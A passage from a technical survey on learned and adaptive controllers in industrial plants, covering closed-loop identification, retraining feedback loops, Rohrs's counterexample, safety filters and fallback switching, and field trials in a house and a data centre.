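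This matters wherever the fallback is manual control. A year of steady automatic operation fits the stable plant and the unstable one equally well. An operator who switches the controller off has time to think if the plant is stable, but on the unstable one, if a step lasts a minute, a deviation of one point passes ten points within seven minutes. The operator must then stabilise the plant by hand, perhaps without recent practice. Physical knowledge can sometimes show which plant it is, since an engineer who can work out $b$ from the size of the valve can calculate $a$ from the data, but a purely data-driven model lacks that knowledge.

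The same ambiguity can lead to a faulty redesign. The pair (0.5, 0.1) also fits the record, and an engineer who believed it would conclude that a gain of 5 removes a deviation in one step. On the stable plant, that gain multiplies the deviation by −1.6 at each step, so the deviation changes sign and grows by 60 per cent each time.

Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023) suggests that closed-loop data most often come from recordings of normal operation, as in many production plants. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying a plant under linear, noise-free feedback with no outside signal. In a later survey, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström found that some common methods fail on closed-loop data, but others give correct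 estimates in a number of cases, and these are not necessarily less accurate.

Delay can help. If the controller in the example acted on the previous measurement, the plant would follow $y(k+1)=a\,y(k)-bK\,y(k-1)+e(k)$. The two coefficients are separate, so the data determine both $a$ and $b$. Shardt and Huang, in *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, cite earlier work showing that data without set-point changes are usable only if delays are long enough or sampling is fast enough. A record can also be good for one purpose and not another. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a simple example in which closed-loop data determine one of the plant's parameters but cannot separate another from the controller's gain.

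Neural networks have the same problem, and noise adds to it. Boroujeni, Meroi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* that fitting a model directly to commands and measurements can produce a wrong model of the plant even with infinite data, because feedback carries the noise into both. Suppose hot weather warms a reactor and the controller opens the cooling valve. The data then pair an open valve with a high temperature, and a model without a weather input may learn that cooling heats the reactor.

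### Keeping the data informative

Data allow an engineer to estimate every parameter if the signals vary in enough different ways. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, give the standard condition, persistent excitation. Collect the signals that the model uses at step $k$ in a vector $\phi_k$, here $(y(k),u(k))$. They are persistently exciting if some window length $T$ and some $\alpha>0$ exist such that

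$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+T}\phi_k\phi_k^{\top}\succeq\alpha I\quad\text{for every }t.$$

The condition requires every window of that length to contain at least a minimum amount of variation in every direction. The example fails this condition because $u$ is always $-Ky$, so all the data points lie on one line. With $K=1$, adding the same amount to $a$ and $b$ doesn't change any forecast along that line, but adding 0.5 to both turns the stable plant into the unstable one.

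Changing the set point or the gain breaks the pattern. If the controller uses $u=K(r-y)$ and an operator raises the set point $r$ by 1, the level rises by 0.5 in the next step on the stable plant and by 1.0 on the unstable one, apart from noise. With $K=0.8$, 50% of a deviation remains after one step on the stable plant and 60% on the unstable one.

Engineers can also add a small random test signal to the command. If its standard deviation is half that of the noise, the standard error of the estimate of $b$ after $N$ steps is about $2/\sqrt N$. After 400 steps the error is 0.1, small enough to tell a $b$ of 0.5 from a $b$ of 1.0. The signal increases fluctuations in the level by about 3 per cent on the stable plant and 12 per cent on the unstable one.

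That would be harder to accept in a real plant, which runs close to its limits for profit and has many more parameters. Himmel and colleagues note that past data often no longer match a chemical plant, because equipment ages or operators change how they run it. New experiments often require stopping production, and makers of bulk chemicals may not be able to afford the loss.

In dual control, the controller chooses each command partly to regulate the plant and partly to learn about it, so it experiments more when its uncertainty would make regulation worse. An operator will therefore sometimes see the valve move when nothing in the level explains it.

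Annaswamy and Fradkov stress that an adaptive controller can track its target without ever learning the plant's true parameters. Good control makes learning them harder, because the controlled variable hardly moves, so the data contain little information about them. Inaccurate parameters become a problem when someone uses the model for another purpose, such as redesigning the controller or predicting what the plant will do without it.

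### Retraining on the controller's own results

Retraining is the usual response when a model's forecasts get worse. Perdomo and colleagues study what happens when the new data depend on the old model. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\mathcal D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using that model, and $\ell$ the loss, a measure of forecast error. Each round of retraining picks the model that would have done best on the data its predecessor produced:

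$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Suppose a recurring disturbance would push the level 10 points too high without intervention. The model forecasts a peak of $\theta$ points, and the controller's proportional response lowers the peak by $s\theta$. Engineers then retrain the model on the observed peaks without including the controller's action as an input, so the next forecast is $10-s\theta$.

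| Effect of action, $s$ | Successive forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles at 6.67 |
| 1.0 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates forever |
| 1.2 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.9 | Swings ever more widely |

The general theorem gives a condition of the same form. Let $\varepsilon$ bound how far the data distribution moves per unit change in the parameters. Retraining converges if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, where $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss and $\beta$ bounds how fast its slope can change. For squared error in this example, $\gamma=\beta$ and $\varepsilon=s$, so the limit on $s$ is exactly 1.

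Retraining can converge on a forecast that is wrong about how the plant would behave without the controller. At $s=0.5$ the final forecast of 6.67 matches the observed peaks exactly, and retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Yet the forecast is a third lower than the peak that would occur with the controller off. An engineer who used it to decide whether the plant could run without the controller would be badly misled, and checks against recent data would not reveal the error.

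Perdomo and colleagues also give an example similar to the 100 warnings. Any forecast probability of at least one half prevents the event, and any lower one allows it. Retraining then alternates between forecasting that the event is certain to happen and that it is certain not to. The best available forecast is one half, which is always off by one half.

The theorem does not generally cover neural networks, because their training loss usually lacks the required curvature. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, confirms that retraining has no convergence guarantee if any of the assumptions fails. Retraining may still converge in practice. The theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution of data, which is doubtful for a heat exchanger that slowly fouls.

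In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier versions of the model as well as the latest one. In the level example, giving equal weight to the data from the last two models raises the limit on $s$ from 1 to 2. The forecasts at $s=1.2$ then settle at about 4.5, which is even further from the true 10, so the method stops the swings but does not remove the bias. Removing the bias requires giving the model the action as an input and training it on a record in which the action varies independently of the forecast.

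### Rohrs's counterexample

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains continuously, which is the limiting case of retraining. By 1980 theorists had proved that several such designs were stable, assuming the designer knew certain facts about the plant's structure. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed that these designs could become unstable if that knowledge was slightly wrong.

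Their simulated plant was mainly a simple first-order process, like a tank that approaches a new temperature at a steadily falling rate. Like every real plant, it also had some fast, heavily damped behaviour that the design left out. The controller adjusted two gains, one acting on the set point and the other, the feedback gain, acting on the measurement. In one run, the set point was constant and a small sinusoidal disturbance affected the measurement. The output appeared to settle into a steady ripple, but the feedback gain kept drifting until the loop became unstable.

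The cause is the rule that adjusts the gain, which multiplies the error by the measurement and adds up the product over time. Both contain the disturbance, a sine wave whose square is positive on average, so the sum grows for as long as the disturbance lasts. The gain started at a size of 0.65. A standard stability calculation for the simulated plant with a fixed gain gives a limit of about 17. This limit exists only because of the ignored fast behaviour.

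A smaller disturbance only postponed the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability varied with the inverse square of the disturbance left in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the time about four times as long. An operator watching only the output would have had little warning. A fatal accident involving an adaptive controller had already destroyed an X-15 research aircraft in 1967.

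In a commentary printed with the paper, Karl Johan Åström argued that the infinite drift came from uninformative data. A constant set point contains enough information to determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so the gains could slide along a curve of equally good values, much as $a$ and $b$ can slide along their line in the earlier example. He recommended varying the set point slowly, and strongly enough to outweigh the disturbance. If the plant could not provide such a set point, the controller should add perturbations or stop adapting, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues accepted that excitation could help but warned that it might let a controller tolerate only an extremely small error.

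Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a related failure, called bursting, for the plant equation in the earlier example. The gain drifts unnoticed until the factor $a-bK$ gets close to −1, and the level begins to oscillate. The oscillation gives the controller the information it was missing, so it corrects its gain and the level settles, after which the drift can start again.

### How later adaptive control responded

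The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) covers three changes to the adjustment rule. A dead zone stops the adjustment when the error is small enough that noise could explain it. Normalisation shrinks the adjustment when the signals are large. Projection keeps the gains within limits the designer sets in advance.

Projection largely solves the problem Rohrs raised. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, proved that it keeps all signals bounded for any set-point signal and for a class of ignored dynamics that includes Rohrs's. The proof covers plants with a first-order model, and bounded signals may still be far from their targets. The designer also has to choose the bound that projection enforces. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection stopped the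 drift in experiments, but that there is no well-defined procedure for choosing the bound. In Rohrs's example, a sensible bound would be well below 17, but the figure of 17 depends on the dynamics the designer left out.

Other research made Åström's condition more exact. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, a class of adaptive systems stays bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a known multiple of the largest disturbance. Engineers should therefore size a test signal for the worst disturbance the plant is likely to meet, but operators may not accept a signal that large.

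### Frozen models, fresh data and drift detection

Freezing a model after training removes the drift caused by adaptation, but the model may then be wrong in the states the controller drives the plant into. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, tested this on a simulated joint that becomes stiffer as it bends. A conventional controller kept the joint stable during small movements while a neural network learned to correct the remaining error. Lippi then froze the network and commanded larger movements, with the conventional controller still running. The joint diverged in 64 of 100 runs. A separate model, fitted with a method that removes the bias from closed-loop data, also tracked poorly once frozen.

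The table gives the mean squared tracking error. The first four rows are averages over the 36 runs in which the frozen network did not diverge, and the last row comes from a separate comparison.

| Controller | Tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With frozen network | 0.122 |
| With network that keeps learning, limited step size | 0.0044 |
| With network that learns too fast | 19.3 |
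| Classical adaptive controller | 0.0062 |

Lippi, who works for an AI company, concludes that continued learning at a limited rate is necessary, but the simulation supports a narrower conclusion. In the small training movements, the stiffening term was at most about 0.004, well below the typical noise of 0.025, so the network had almost no chance to learn it. Lippi, not the network, introduced the larger movements, and much of the failure came from ordinary extrapolation beyond the training data. The classical adaptive controller did nearly as well as the best network.

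Retraining on closed-loop data can work if the loop is stabilized first. *Offline accuracy is not enough* (2026) describes a neural network that estimates the motion of a simulated fluid from sensors on a wall, so that a controller can oppose it. An estimator that was accurate on recorded data made the loop unstable. Constraining the estimator's output restored stability, and up to two rounds of retraining on data from the running loop brought performance close to that of a controller with direct access to the flow. The simulation supplied the true flow velocity for every training example, whereas a plant would need a laboratory analysis or an extra instrument to obtain true values.

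*When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) reports a less successful attempt with a network that replaced part of a physics simulation and ran on its own output. Adding states from such runs to the training data delayed the eventual crash but didn't prevent it. One version lasted 2,625 steps. When retrained five times from different random starting points, it lasted between 666 and 1,862 steps, which suggests that one good run is also weak evidence that a retrained controller works.

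Engineers also have to decide when to retrain, and it helps to know why the data have shifted. Equipment wear calls for new data, but each round of retraining may worsen a shift that the model itself caused. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect such self-caused drift in data streams. Gradual drift is harder to detect than sudden drift. In tests on images, not plant data, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) took about a quarter longer both to detect gradual drift and to recover from it. Industrial data can drift over a few months, as Petuum found with cement data between June and August.

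Most drift detectors check for growing forecast errors, but feedback can also keep those errors from growing when the plant changes. If wear turned the stable plant of the earlier example into the unstable one, $a-bK$ would still be 0.4 and the forecasts would stay as accurate as before. A planned set-point change would expose the difference, because the level would respond twice as strongly in the first step.

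## Limits, safety filters and fallback control around a learned controller

Engineers can seldom bound a learned model's error everywhere, so they can put a simpler device between the learned controller and the plant. The simplest devices clip commands to set limits. More elaborate ones forecast a command's effect, then change the command as little as possible or switch the plant to fallback control. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* explains why training alone rarely suffices. Process plants typically need their constraints met at every step, including during training, whereas standard constrained learning methods mainly keep violations low on average after training.

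### Limits on moves and on the operating range

A simple limit doesn't require a model of the process. In the distillation column, an engineer might let the learned controller choose any level target between 40 and 60 per cent and change it by at most one point every five minutes. A controller that steadily moved the target in the wrong direction would need 50 minutes to get from 50 to 60 per cent, so operators would have time to notice. Some limits apply in only one direction. On a reactor, the learned controller might be free to open the cooling valve further than the conventional controller would, but not to close it further, so its mistakes would waste cooling water instead of overheating the reactor.

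Limits also slow down correct responses. If a valve may move only two points a minute and an upset requires a move of ten, the correction takes five minutes. In a loop that already has a delay, this extra lag can start an oscillation.

Limiting the size of each change does not limit how far a long series of changes can go. In Rosenthal's simulated column, a rate limiter restricted how fast the language model's purity targets could change. After a rise in feed flow at one operating point, the model began proposing the column's drifted purity as the new target in 6 of 10 runs, and it kept doing so as the column drifted further. In one run, the bottom product was heading for 69 per cent of the lighter component instead of 1 per cent. A one-line change to the prompt stopped this in all ten runs. A fixed limit on purity would also have stopped the drift eventually, because it does not move with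 the target.

Engineers can also design the control system to ignore the model whenever the plant leaves the range in which they trust it, as Petuum's cement system does. Checking each measurement separately misses unusual combinations. A high feed rate and a low steam pressure may each be common in the training data but never occur there together. If the ranges are tight, the system may also ignore the model too often. If 20 measurements vary independently and each is within its range 99 per cent of the time, at least one is outside its range 18 per cent of the time.

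*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) addresses the earlier decision of whether to connect a trained controller at all. Its procedure simulates the controller under sensor noise, delays and drift, concentrating the runs near the border between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. It then approves the controller, rejects it or abstains, and the plant stays on PID or MPC unless the controller is approved. In simulations of a paper machine and a chemical plant, 4.4 per cent of the approved controllers were unsafe, meaning that they failed in more than 5 per cent of the simulated conditions. The rate for the best alternative was 8.6 per cent.

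The formal guarantee is looser. The chance that a new controller is both unsafe and approved is at most 10 per cent, assuming the new controller comes from the same population as the ones used for calibration. An engineer who trains twenty controllers and submits the best one breaks that assumption. Even at 4.4 per cent, about one in 23 approved controllers would be unsafe, so the plant still needs protection while the controller runs.

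### Simplex

Lui Sha described the best-known form of such protection, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, calls it a technique for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. An unverified high-performance controller normally runs the plant, a simple verified controller serves as a backup, and a monitor switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use.

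*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the verified controller only has to maintain or recover safety. A fallback for the column could hold the level and reduce the heat without making any saleable product.

The monitor uses a set $\mathcal A$ of states from which the fallback is certain to bring the plant back without breaking a limit. It predicts the state that the learned command would produce and allows the command only if that state is in $\mathcal A$. As long as the prediction is right, the fallback can still bring the plant back at the next step, so this guarantee requires no proof about the learned controller.

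Whether a state belongs to $\mathcal A$ depends on how fast the level is changing as well as on the level itself. Suppose a tank has a limit of 10 and inflow exceeds outflow by 1.5 units a step. The fallback can reduce this excess by 0.5 a step, so after the handover the level still rises by 1 and then by 0.5. If the handover happens at a level of 9, the level will peak at 10.5. If the excess were only 0.5, a handover at the same level would keep the tank within its limit.

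If engineers make $\mathcal A$ smaller than necessary, the monitor takes control away too often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by computing separate sets in advance for different operating conditions and for two fallback controllers. The method was tested on a wheeled robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. The robot stayed within the limit when faults were injected, and the method also protected a robot steered by a neural network. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The sets covered only two variables, the robot's sideways error and its heading error. Such sets become much harder to compute as variables are added, and Rosenthal's simulated column has 82 variables.

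### Forward invariance and control barrier functions

Being within the limits now does not guarantee staying there. If a tank's level is 9.8 and a command that will add 0.5 is already on its way, the level will pass 10 whatever the controller does next. Schoellig and colleagues therefore define safety through forward invariance. A set $\mathcal S$ is forward invariant if

$$x_0\in\mathcal S\quad\Rightarrow\quad x_k\in\mathcal S\ \text{ for all }k\ge 0.$$

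If the whole set lies within the limits, a plant that starts in it never breaks them, though it may never settle either.

A control barrier function $h$ describes such a set by a single number, which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the tank, $h(x)=10-x$ is the remaining room. The filter takes the proposed command $u_{\text{des}}$ and solves

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(f(x_k,u))-c\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k).$$

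Here $f$ is the model's forecast, $c$ is a margin for its error, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the remaining room the plant may use in one step. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a one-line proof that if the forecast never overstates the room by more than $c$, then $h(x_k)\ge(1-\gamma)^k h(x_0)$, so $h(x_k)$ is never negative if $h(x_0)$ is not.

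Suppose the tank follows

$$x(k+1)=x(k)+u(k)+w(k),$$

and the engineer assumes that the disturbance $w$ never exceeds 0.5. With $\gamma=1$ and $c=0.5$, the condition becomes $x+u+0.5\le 10$. At level 9 the learned controller proposes $u=1$, and the filter cuts it to 0.5. The worst disturbance the engineer allowed for then brings the level to exactly 10. If the real disturbance is 0.8, the level reaches 10.3. The guarantee is only as good as the assumed bound.

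When the level is 10.3, the filter allows no command above −0.8, so the level returns to the limit or below at the next step if the disturbance is back within its bound. The pump must be able to remove 0.8 units in a step for this to work. If it could remove only 0.3 while disturbances kept adding 0.5, the level would rise by 0.2 a step whatever the filter did.

A smaller $\gamma$ makes the filter restrict commands earlier. At $\gamma=0.5$, it allows commands up to 0.5 at level 8 and none above zero at level 9. Restricting them earlier is gentler on the equipment but keeps the plant further from the limit.

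### Predictive safety filters

For a nonlinear plant with many variables, a valid $h$ is hard to find. A predictive safety filter avoids the search by planning ahead. At each step it solves

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\ &\|u_0-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\\ \text{subject to}\quad &x_0=x_k,\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\\ &g(x_i,u_i)\le 0\ \text{ for }i<T,\quad x_T\in\mathcal S_f.\end{aligned}$$

The function $g$ contains the plant's limits, and $\mathcal S_f$ is a terminal set, as in MPC, but the goal is to stay as close as possible to the learned controller's command. The filter passes that command on unchanged if a safe plan can start with it, and otherwise makes the smallest change that allows a safe plan. By the shifted-plan argument for MPC, finding a safe plan now guarantees that one exists at the next step, again provided the plant follows the model.

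Shielding, a variant that needs less computation, checks only one fixed fallback. It simulates the fallback from the state that the learned command would produce and rejects the command if the fallback fails to reach safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses this check on a simulated car, where it is provably valid because a stopped car is safe. An industrial plant may have no such safe end state, since a reactor can keep heating after its feed stops.

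Engineers can also use a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute the largest safe set directly, working backwards from every state that breaks a limit. With ten grid points per variable, six variables require a million points, and the same paper gives six variables as the practical maximum.

### When the filter's model is wrong

A filter that forecasts can fail for the same reasons as the controller it checks. Suppose commands to the tank take effect one step late and the filter ignores this. At level 9 it allows a command of 0.5. A disturbance of 0.5 raises the level to 9.5, and the filter then allows nothing more. But the earlier command now takes effect and, with another disturbance of 0.5, raises the level to 10.5, although no disturbance exceeded the assumed bound. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) corrects for this by applying the filter to the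 state predicted for the time the command will take effect. It treats the remaining prediction error as a disturbance, so a more accurate forecast gives a stronger guarantee.

A model fitted to closed-loop data can have the wrong $b$, the effect of a command, and still forecast well while commands follow the usual rule. When a filter changes the command, the forecast error equals the error in $b$ times the difference between the filtered command and the usual one. The forecast is therefore least reliable when the filter changes the command most.

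The usual protection is a larger margin $c$, which slows the system down. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, measured this slowdown on a simulated robot crossing a maze, in 200 runs per setting. A step that breaks the barrier condition moves the robot towards an obstacle faster than the filter should allow, but does not necessarily cause a collision.

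| Filter | Steps that broke the barrier condition | Mean time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 42.2 s |
| No margin | 24.9% | 48.7 s |
| Margin adjusted during the run | 7.4% | 51.3 s |
| Full margin | 0.0% | 54.4 s |

The adjusted margin starts at its full size, and a statistical test then identifies smaller margins that are still adequate. In an example that allows errors to exceed the margin 10 per cent of the time, an evidence score is multiplied by 1.05 at each step where the error is inside a candidate margin and by 0.55 at each step where it is outside. The candidate passes when its score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if every error is inside the margin. The engineer can check the score at every step without weakening the test.

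In the maze, the method allowed a 30 per cent risk of an excess error at each step, so the violations in the third row are to be expected. It also requires a starting margin that is known to be large enough, and a limit on how quickly the risk can grow. A plant with a hard limit would have to run more slowly, as in the last row, and its operators would still need to know how large the full margin has to be.

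### Filters for neural-network models

Until recently, most predictive filters used physical models or Gaussian processes. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues built one on an ensemble of five neural networks in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026). The filter treats the model as reliable in regions where the five forecasts agree closely, and every plan has to stay within those regions. The proof assumes that agreement implies accuracy. This assumption may fail because all five networks learn from the same data and share its gaps.

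On three simulated systems, they compared the new filter with an older one that lacks this restriction. The last two columns give the new filter's range across eight training runs.

| System | State variables | Steps with no safe plan, new and old filter | Commands changed after training | Average time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 11 and 142 | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 382 and 3,660 | 46–96% | 0.27–1.68 s |
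| Drone | 12 | 430 and 664 | 81–100% | 10–25.8 s |

The new filter also reduced constraint violations, and the controllers performed about as well as they did without a filter. On the drone, however, it changed at least 80% of commands, though often only slightly. A ten-second delay is too long for a drone's commands but would be acceptable for a supervisor that sets purity targets every five minutes, although a column has many more variables than a drone.

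These results come from a simplified version of the filter, which omits some error terms and, as Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge, loses the formal guarantee. The improvement over the older filter is therefore an experimental result on three small systems.

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) examines a related weakness in the set where the plan has to end. Engineers often use a neural network to approximate this set for nonlinear systems, and the guarantee no longer holds if the approximation is not exactly invariant. Choosing a smaller set as a precaution does not solve the problem, because the system may be unable to stay inside it. For example, a tank level that alternately rises and falls by four units can stay between 0 and 10 forever, but not between 4 and 6. The paper defines broader kinds of safe set that the state may leave for a few steps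 if it can return. On a simulated six-joint robot arm, controllers built this way broke fewer constraints than existing methods.

The filter itself can also be learned. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and provides a safety certificate, but only for linear dynamics.

### Handing over control

A handover to the fallback controller can cause trouble even when the monitor acts in time. Learned controllers often run a plant closer to its limits than operators would, so a fallback tuned for cautious operation may take over in a state it was not designed for. The fallback's internal state may also be out of date.

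For example, the PID controller on the column's level might have a set point of 50 per cent and an integral term of 36 points of valve opening when a learned controller takes over. The learned controller then holds the level at 52 per cent for an hour with the valve 40 per cent open. If the idle PID controller keeps calculating, its integral term grows by one point a minute and reaches 96. The proportional term adds 4, so the valve jumps from 40 per cent to fully open when the PID controller takes back control.

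Bumpless transfer prevents the jump by setting the integral term to 36 at the moment of the switch, so that the PID controller's first command matches the valve's present position. The controller then removes the two-point error gradually. This is the right behaviour after a planned handover, but if the monitor intervened because the learned controller had put the valve in a dangerous position, a smooth start keeps it there, so the fallback should move the valve at once. The engineer has to include that move when working out which states are recoverable.

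Repeatedly switching between a learned controller and its fallback can destabilise a plant even if both controllers are stable. Suppose each controller halves the deviations in level and temperature at every step, measured in suitable units. The learned controller also adds 1.5 times the temperature deviation to the level deviation, and the fallback adds 1.5 times the level deviation to the temperature deviation. Either controller would settle the plant alone, but if they alternate every step, starting with the learned controller, level and temperature deviations of 1 and 1 grow to 2.7 and 8.9 after four steps.

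A minimum dwell time, during which the monitor may not switch again, gives the disturbance from each switch time to fade. It should apply only to the return to learned control, because an emergency handover to the fallback must not be delayed. In this example, the shortest fallback period that guarantees the plant will settle is five steps, however briefly the learned controller runs in between.

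Fast switching also wears out equipment. Jäger and colleagues point out that a barrier-function filter near its boundary can turn on and off with every small fluctuation, making the actuator chatter. Blending the two commands gradually is smoother, but if the learned controller commands +10 and the fallback −10, an equal blend is zero. Jäger and colleagues instead return control to the learned controller only when the plant is well inside the region where the fallback has proved stable. For a tank, a monitor might switch to the fallback at level 9 and switch back below 8. This prevents chatter at the boundary, but a bad learned controller could still repeatedly drive the level back up to 9.

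A backup trajectory that engineers have certified in advance, or that the filter has just checked, deals with the inherited state directly. A predictive filter has one at every step, because its last successful plan ends in a safe set. If it cannot find a new plan, it can follow the rest of the old one. Frauenknecht and colleagues do this. When the stored plan runs out, the full theory requires a proven controller, but their simplified filter passes the learned command through unchecked.

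Rosenthal's safety gate used a less reliable backup, the last target it had accepted. The gate copied the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead under the proposed purity targets and switched to the backup if any of nine constraints failed. At the operating point where the language model followed the drift, this cut the worst accumulated purity error from 11.5 to 0.77. But the gate had accepted the early steps of the drift, so the backup had drifted too. In one case the gate blocked the model's return to the specification because the forecast violated a constraint on the way.

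In a larger set of runs, the gate blocked 590 proposals. In 318 cases it replaced an off-specification target with the specification. In another 221 the blocked target was already the specification, so the replacement changed nothing. The other 51 blocks ended the run because no earlier target was available. Most blocks occurred because the specified purity of 99 per cent was also the upper safety limit, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. The gate's model was also an exact copy of the column, an advantage it would not have in a real plant.

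### Filters and independent shutdown

A safety instrumented system acts later and more crudely than a filter, but it needs much less information. Suppose the tank overflows at 12 and a separate system stops all inflow when its own sensor reads 10.5 or more. If the level can rise by at most 1.5 in a step, the tank cannot overflow. This guarantee also depends on an assumed bound, but the engineer can work it out from the size of the pumps and pipes, without a model of the controller.

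| Event | Safety filter | Safety instrumented system |
|---|---|---|
| The learned controller asks for too much inflow | Cuts the command before it takes effect | Acts only if the level reaches 10.5 |
| A disturbance exceeds the assumed bound | Corrects it one step late | Stops the inflow if the level reaches 10.5 |
| The control sensor reads two units low | Allows the level to pass 10 | Detects the high level with its own sensor |
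| The control valve sticks open | Sends a command that has no effect | Closes a separate shut-off valve |
| Product quality drifts within the level limits | Acts only if quality is one of its constraints | Does not act |

The filter avoids many expensive shutdowns, and the shutdown system covers faults that make the filter useless. This works only if the two do not fail together. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate equipment remains vulnerable to shared design faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces the risk. According to research cited in *GURU* (2026), the main concern about shared faults in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy.

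Suppose a filter misses one dangerous event in 100 and the shutdown system is designed to miss one in 1,000. If the failures are independent, one event in 100,000 gets past both. If half of the filter's misses come from a faulty level sensor that the shutdown system also uses, at least one event in 200 gets past both.

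## Trials that compare learned controllers with conventional ones

Proofs and safety filters depend on assumptions about the plant, so engineers also run learned controllers on real plants and compare them with conventional ones. A plant can run only one controller at a time, so the weather, the load and the state of the equipment differ between runs. A measured saving is convincing only if the experimenters allow for these differences, hold both controllers to the same limits and tune the conventional one well.

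### Reinforcement learning and MPC in an occupied house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested both methods on the heat pump of a 1920s house in Indiana. Every hour, each supervisory controller planned the next 24 hours and sent the thermostat a set point, which the heat pump's own controls followed. The baseline was a constant thermostat setting. A fixed rule kept both controllers from choosing a set point below 17 °C, and the occupants could report discomfort at any time.

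Both controllers used the same simple thermal model. An engineer fitted it once for MPC, while the reinforcement-learning controller began by imitating the existing controls, then adjusted its model and its priorities every night. MPC alternated with the baseline during the winter of 2022–23, but reinforcement learning ran in early 2025 and was compared with a baseline from a different winter. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

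| | Constant setting | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Mean indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4–30.9) | 20.9% (2.6–38.4) |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature too | – | 11.3% (7.3–15.2) | 8.0% (4.1–11.9) |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

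The difference in savings between the two controllers is well within the margin of error. Much of the saving came from keeping the house cooler, which anyone can do by turning down the thermostat. Based on the study's fitted line for the constant setting, holding the house at 18.3 °C instead of 19.9 °C would cut energy use by about 16 per cent on a day averaging 0 °C outdoors.

The occupants complained of discomfort three times under the reinforcement-learning controller, first on the second day. Communication and measurement faults interrupted the controller five times, for about seven days in total. Its model also drifted into a physically impossible state, in which sunshine cooled the house. The training data contained mostly constant set points, so they lacked the variation that makes closed-loop data informative. The controller nevertheless saved energy, but most of its parameters were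 still changing when the trial ended.

A lost command does more harm to a controller that keeps learning than to MPC, which only misses one adjustment. If the learning controller records the command as carried out, it will train on false data. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the set point back from the thermostat before using the data.

Reinforcement learning's clearest advantage was that it needed less labour. The researchers estimate that setting it up in another house would take six engineer-days, against nine for MPC, including four days for sensors and connections in each case. Even one engineer-day could cost more than $1,000, which they equate to several years of energy savings in a typical home. They also cite a test in a commercial building where a data-driven form of MPC saved over 50 per cent and reinforcement learning saved 48 per cent. Communication errors often caused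 the failures in that test too.

### A day of learned control on a server floor

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) let a learned controller directly operate the cooling equipment on a Google server floor. The floor had dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a chilled-water valve. In the conventional system, every unit had its own manually tuned PID controller, and supervisory software intervened when some units did little while others ran at full capacity.

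The learned controller used model predictive control (MPC) with a linear model. To fit the model, the researchers varied the fans and valves at random for three hours, keeping them within ranges known from past data to be safe and limiting the size of each change. The controller then planned the settings for all the units together every 30 seconds.

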